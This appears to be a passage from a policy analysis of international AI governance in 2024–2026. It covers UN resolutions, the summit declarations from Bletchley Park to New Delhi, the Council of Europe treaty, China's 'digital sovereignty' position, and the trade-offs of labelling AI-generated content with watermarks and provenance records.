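The events of 2026 partly support both sides. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting and Xi still discussed AI safety, so Washington has not had to offer chips in exchange for talks. But it has obtained little from China beyond a channel with no published rules and a general statement about human control.

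The two governments rank the dangers of AI differently. China's main test for chatbots covers political content far more than weapons, though a separate framework from 2024 includes the loss of human control over AI. In the United States, Trump has resisted most new rules, and his officials talk chiefly about cyberattacks, terrorists and Chinese competition. But two governments can fear an event to different degrees, or for different reasons, and still both want to hear about it quickly.

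Rivals have made narrow exchanges of safety methods before. In the 1960s American officials told their Soviet counterparts about the electronic locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Sharing a method for containing a runaway AI agent could make sense for the same reason. Sharing the results of tests on a particular model would be riskier, because they would reveal what it can do.

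The closest precedent between the United States and China is less encouraging. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Both governments published the promise, and security companies could watch for violations on their customers' networks. The American firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, although the decline had begun before the promise was made. By late 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying publicly that China was violating the agreement. Outsiders could see this promise being kept for a while and then broken, but they would not be able to see whether a promise about an AI system inside either country's military command was being kept.

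## UN resolutions and summit declarations on AI

Almost every government has accepted some general statement on AI. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote, one led by the United States and one by China. In February 2026 the United States, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration of an AI summit in New Delhi. These texts contain hardly any duties that an outsider could check. The New Delhi declaration, which has the most signatories of any summit text, mentions neither disinformation nor human rights.

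### The two resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) began as an American draft with more than 50 sponsors, most of them democracies. By the time the Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/265 on 21 March 2024, it had more than 120 sponsors, including China but not Russia. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, 78/311, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Its 28 original sponsors included Iran, Syria and Cuba, according to the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024). The UN General Assembly's official record, *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the General Assembly during its seventy-eighth session* (2024), shows that the United States, Britain and Russia had also become sponsors by the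 day of adoption.

The American-led resolution warns that badly designed or malicious AI could "undermine information integrity and access to information". It defines neither term. A German official could read "information integrity" as protection against foreign networks that imitate news sites, and a Chinese official as protection against rumours about the Communist Party. However, a government that blocks news sites also undermines access to information, and the resolution does not state which concern takes priority.

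When the Assembly adopted the text, the US ambassador warned that deepfakes could "undercut the integrity of political debates", according to SC World's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. Within a year the Trump administration was treating much government work against disinformation as censorship. So the meaning of these phrases can change within one democracy as well as between political systems.

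The resolution is stronger on human rights than its critics might expect. Paragraph 5 calls on states to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate without breaking human rights law, or that create "undue risks" for people's rights. ARTICLE 19's *UN*, a joint statement by the free-speech group and other campaigners, strongly praised this sentence. But most systems have some lawful use. Police can use facial recognition to find a lost child, so a government that uses the same system on protesters can argue that the system can be operated lawfully. Each government also judges for itself which risks are undue.

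The practical measures in paragraph 6 have more qualifications. States should take them "where appropriate", in line with their "national priorities and circumstances" and their own approaches to regulation. ARTICLE 19 and its partners objected to such qualifications. They also objected to the exclusion of military AI, because many systems have both civilian and military uses.

China's resolution does not mention false information, information integrity or labels, although China's own rules cover all of these in detail. Three of its passages require respect for human rights. That wording was a small concession, because the resolution also requires help with AI to follow each developing country's "national needs, policies and priorities". It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which China could cite against American limits on chip exports and the United States could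 cite against Chinese restrictions on foreign companies. Both countries sponsored the resolution without changing these policies.

The capacity-building part of the Chinese resolution did lead to action. Within two months, according to China's foreign minister, China and the UN secretariat held a first training workshop in Shanghai for representatives of nearly 40 countries. Outsiders can check whether a workshop took place, but "capacity-building" could mean training in crop forecasting or in monitoring social media, and the resolution does not distinguish between them.

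### The Global Digital Compact

The most specific universal text on content is the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to its Pact for the Future. Governments promised to promote "information integrity, tolerance and respect" online and to cooperate against disinformation and hate speech, in line with international law. They also asked companies to identify AI-generated material.

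Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact that would have barred the UN from intervening in matters within states' domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it, so the Pact does not include the clause, but it still does not define "disinformation".

One precise promise in the Compact is that governments will refrain from internet shutdowns, which monitoring groups can detect within minutes. Iran, one of the six states that voted with Russia, imposed two long shutdowns in 2026. India, which accepted the Compact, regularly suspends mobile internet in parts of the country. The wording makes the breaches easy to see, but the Compact is not binding and has no penalty for them.

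### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the summits that followed. The wording on content and rights changed each time, as did the list of countries willing to sign.

| Summit | Who signed | Notable absences | Content | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Russia, which Britain did not invite | AI could "amplify risks such as disinformation" | Yes |
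| Seoul, 2024 (leaders' declaration) | 10 countries and the EU | China | No specific rule | Yes, with "democratic values" |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, and the EU | United States and Britain | Risks to "information integrity" | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the United States, China, Russia and the EU | Few large countries | None | None |

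The Bletchley declaration could mention disinformation and still win China's support because it left the response to each country. Governments could classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so China could treat a joke about its president as a risk and Britain could ignore it.

The Seoul summit shows that a country might not sign a text that favours the other side. The leaders' declaration included a promise to protect "democratic values", and China did not sign it. China took part in the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign that meeting's statement either.

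The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. It gave no detailed explanation, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that stopping a child abuser online was quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

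The New Delhi declaration restored broad support, with signatories including Russia, Saudi Arabia and all the main Western powers (ThePrint, 2026). The full text, reproduced by Bhavsar (2026) in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its section on security supports "industry-led voluntary measures", and its preamble promises a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs also has a clause on spreading access to AI "while respecting national laws".

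China was probably not the only reason for the omission of human rights, since it had accepted references to them at Bletchley, at Paris and in both UN resolutions. The American government had become hostile to rules on disinformation, and India wanted a summit about access and development. Leaving out the disputed subjects was the simplest way to satisfy all three governments.

Signing also required very little of Washington. At the same summit, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. A government could hardly break it, so the long list of signatories is not evidence of a workable agreement.

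### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to set up two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the technology's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners.

American support did not last. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* that the United States spoke out against the project in the Security Council a day before the Dialogue's formal launch that September. In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

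The panel took three months to write its first report and presented it in Geneva on 6 July 2026. According to IISD, a Canadian sustainability institute, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI. A scientific panel could help governments that disagree about speech by establishing how easily people can remove a watermark, or how often detection software mistakes a real recording for a fake. It cannot settle whether a government should punish someone for making a fake.

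Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Their statements differed most clearly on rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for more than 130 developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all based their positions on human rights law. Japan, a democracy, did not mention rights in its statement, and neither did Türkiye. A short speech may omit things a government supports, so these omissions are better evidence of priorities than of opposition to rights.

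The EU also asked the Dialogue to consider surveillance and harmful AI-generated content, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*. These concerns can conflict, because a state must monitor what people post to search thoroughly for harmful content.

The two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary instead of asking governments to negotiate one. According to the outline in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas: the promise of AI for development, the gaps between rich and poor countries, human rights (particularly protecting children from AI-related harms), and the need for international cooperation. None of the four areas covers false information.

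Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide by a group that campaigns for human rights online, points out that the summary carries less political weight because it was not negotiated. The lack of negotiation also allowed the co-chairs to record agreement on human rights after a meeting in which the largest group of countries had not mentioned them. A negotiated text might have been weaker on rights, but a government that had approved it line by line would have found it harder to disown.

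Governments may be serious about protecting children. The president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, told the meeting that 99% of deepfakes were reportedly sexual and that 96% targeted women and girls, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Such percentages depend heavily on which websites researchers search. Still, governments have agreed on this kind of content more easily than on political content.

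According to EJIL: Talk!, universal access to AI is the only theme on which the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could produce commitments. Many developing countries had similar priorities in the cybercrime talks. The Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

### A treaty for democracies

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain, the United States and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. Unlike the UN texts, it will bind the states that ratify it. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

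Parties to the treaty must try to ensure that people do not use AI to undermine democratic institutions, and must protect people's ability to form opinions freely. They must also have transparency rules, including rules for identifying AI-generated content where the risks justify it. The treaty does not list prohibited content, so it does not oblige the United States to restrict false political speech. It exempts activities that protect national security, and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. These exceptions exclude much of the surveillance and many of the companies that critics of AI worry about.

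China could in theory accept most of this vocabulary, since it calls its own system a "whole-process people's democracy", but it could not join the treaty on its own initiative. Once the treaty is in force, a country that did not help to write it can join only if it is invited and all the parties consent. The Budapest Convention has a similar rule. Controlling who joins makes vague words less dangerous, because most of the parties have independent courts, but it also keeps out the governments whose behaviour the treaty might most usefully change.

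### China's organisation and "digital sovereignty"

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). China will host the headquarters, and the United States is not a member. Xi Jinping presented the body as China's answer to calls from developing countries.

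Human Rights in China, a campaign group based in New York, notes in its *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that Chinese models still reflect political restrictions and warns that these standards could influence AI systems abroad. Even without any rule on speech, a ministry that builds a public chatbot on a Chinese model may end up with one that refuses questions about Chinese politics. This is not inevitable, because engineers can retrain an open model. American models also carry their makers' restrictions. But a free model might spread one country's limits on content faster than a treaty could.

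Democracies and autocracies still reach some agreements on technology. In September 2026, G20 innovation ministers, including China's representatives, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies under American leadership. Its subjects included innovation policy and worker training.

China set out its wider principles that July in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), submitted to a UN forum on cybersecurity. The paper calls on countries to respect each other's "digital sovereignty", including the right to choose their own AI technologies and path of development. In an accompanying statement, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), the ministry presented the idea as a new step after China's older principle of cyber sovereignty.

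European politicians use "digital sovereignty" too, usually to mean depending less on American cloud companies and chips. A European minister could therefore agree with much of the Chinese paper, including its opposition to forcing countries to take sides. Europeans would find it harder to agree with its opposition to interference in internal affairs and its statement that "private sector governance" should not replace governance by the state. The paper also never mentions human rights.

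A government might ask an American platform to remove the satirical video of its leader announcing his resignation. If the platform refused, the government could complain that a private company was replacing state governance. If another government criticised the request, the first could complain of interference. The paper does not mention satire or any other kind of speech, but its principles would support both complaints.

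The paper also proposes global standards for testing the risks of large AI models. This could work if the tests covered dangers such as cyberattacks, but tests modelled on China's domestic standard would bring in the dispute over political content.

### Could governments share a label?

Labels for AI-made media look like a good candidate for agreement. Governments may disagree about whether a video is harmful or just a joke, but they can all want to know whether AI made it. The American-led resolution encourages watermarks, labels and "provenance mechanisms", which are records of a file's origin and edits. The EU and China already require some AI labels at home.

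The two main techniques are watermarks and provenance data. A watermark is a pattern that the AI tool hides in the image or sound and that software can later detect. Provenance data is a record that the tool attaches to the file and signs with a cryptographic key, so that software can tell if someone has altered the record. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity in 2021 to write a common format for these records. The International Organization for Standardization, whose members include the Chinese and American standards bodies, has been working on an international version.

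A shared format would do well on the first test of an agreement, because a laboratory can check whether a tool marks its output. But labels mostly identify the work of people who are not trying to deceive anyone, since a screenshot usually removes the attached record and people who run open models on their own computers can switch the marking off.

Labels can also cast doubt on authentic material. A person who films police violence may delete the provenance record from the file to protect herself. Officials who treat every unsigned video as suspect then gain a new way to dismiss hers. The governor of San Luis Potosí simply asserted that a video was AI-generated, and a missing label would have seemed to support his claim.

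#### Labels that lead to a person

The resolution refers to tools that help users "determine the origins" of content. The origin could mean the program that made a file or the person who used it, and disclosing one is very different from disclosing the other.

China's labelling rules require the hidden label to contain the provider's name or code and a number for the item of content. The label is meant to inform viewers and does not name the user, but Chinese providers know who their users are. Police who read the number could ask the provider which user made the file, and this can lead to an arrest.

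There is a precedent in colour laser printers, many of which add tiny yellow dots to each page. Manufacturers adopted the dots to help governments fight counterfeiting, and few buyers knew about them. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation showed that the dots from one Xerox model encoded the printer's serial number and the time of printing. In 2017 researchers read the dots on a leaked US National Security Agency document, although investigators seem to have found the leaker through office records.

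There is a reasonable case for traceable labels, since an investigator with a cloned voice recording from a scam could use the label's number to find the scammer's account. Under the UN cybercrime convention, police could request the account details from another country, but a government that severely punishes political satire could make the same request to find a satirist.

A safer common standard would record that AI made or changed the file, and perhaps which tool did so, but not the user's account or a unique number. Police could still investigate scams through bank transfers and phone records. Governments that want to trace users would probably add their own numbers at home, so the international standard would need a clear statement that compliance does not require them. Otherwise an official could defend a national tracking system as implementing the international standard.

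### Who cites these texts?

The best-documented citations come from Chinese diplomats. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) examines 794 Chinese speeches and statements at the UN from 2024 and 2025. After the General Assembly adopted China's resolution, the Chinese mission said the consensus showed the country's "responsible attitude and important leading role" in governing AI. China also urged governments to build on the resolution through a framework that fully respects "national policies and practices".

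The two researchers call China's approach "normative ambiguity", meaning that China promotes principles broad enough to suit any political system and avoids subjects such as surveillance and enforcement. Their count partly supports this. Of the passages in which AI appeared with another theme, 40% concerned development and 13% security. They did not count surveillance as a category, so that finding rests on their reading of the speeches. Most governments also avoid embarrassing subjects at the UN.

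China's position paper of July 2026 is another example of selective citation. China wrote that it was drawing on "international consensus", including the Global Digital Compact, which democracies helped to write. It then argued for digital sovereignty without mentioning the Compact's commitments on human rights or internet shutdowns.

Both examples are diplomatic and make China's general approach look widely accepted. Neither justifies an arrest or a particular censorship rule, so they are weaker evidence of legitimation than the preamble to Ethiopia's terrorism law. A minister also cannot claim that a declaration obliged him to act, as he could with a binding resolution, but he could still use "information integrity" in the title of a law against criticism.

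The government's opponents can quote the same documents. ARTICLE 19 and its partners urged campaigners and states to use the American-led resolution in later negotiations, because every UN member had accepted its sentence on stopping AI systems that violate human rights. A lawyer for a jailed blogger could also cite that sentence, but only a court willing to rule against the government would give it much weight.
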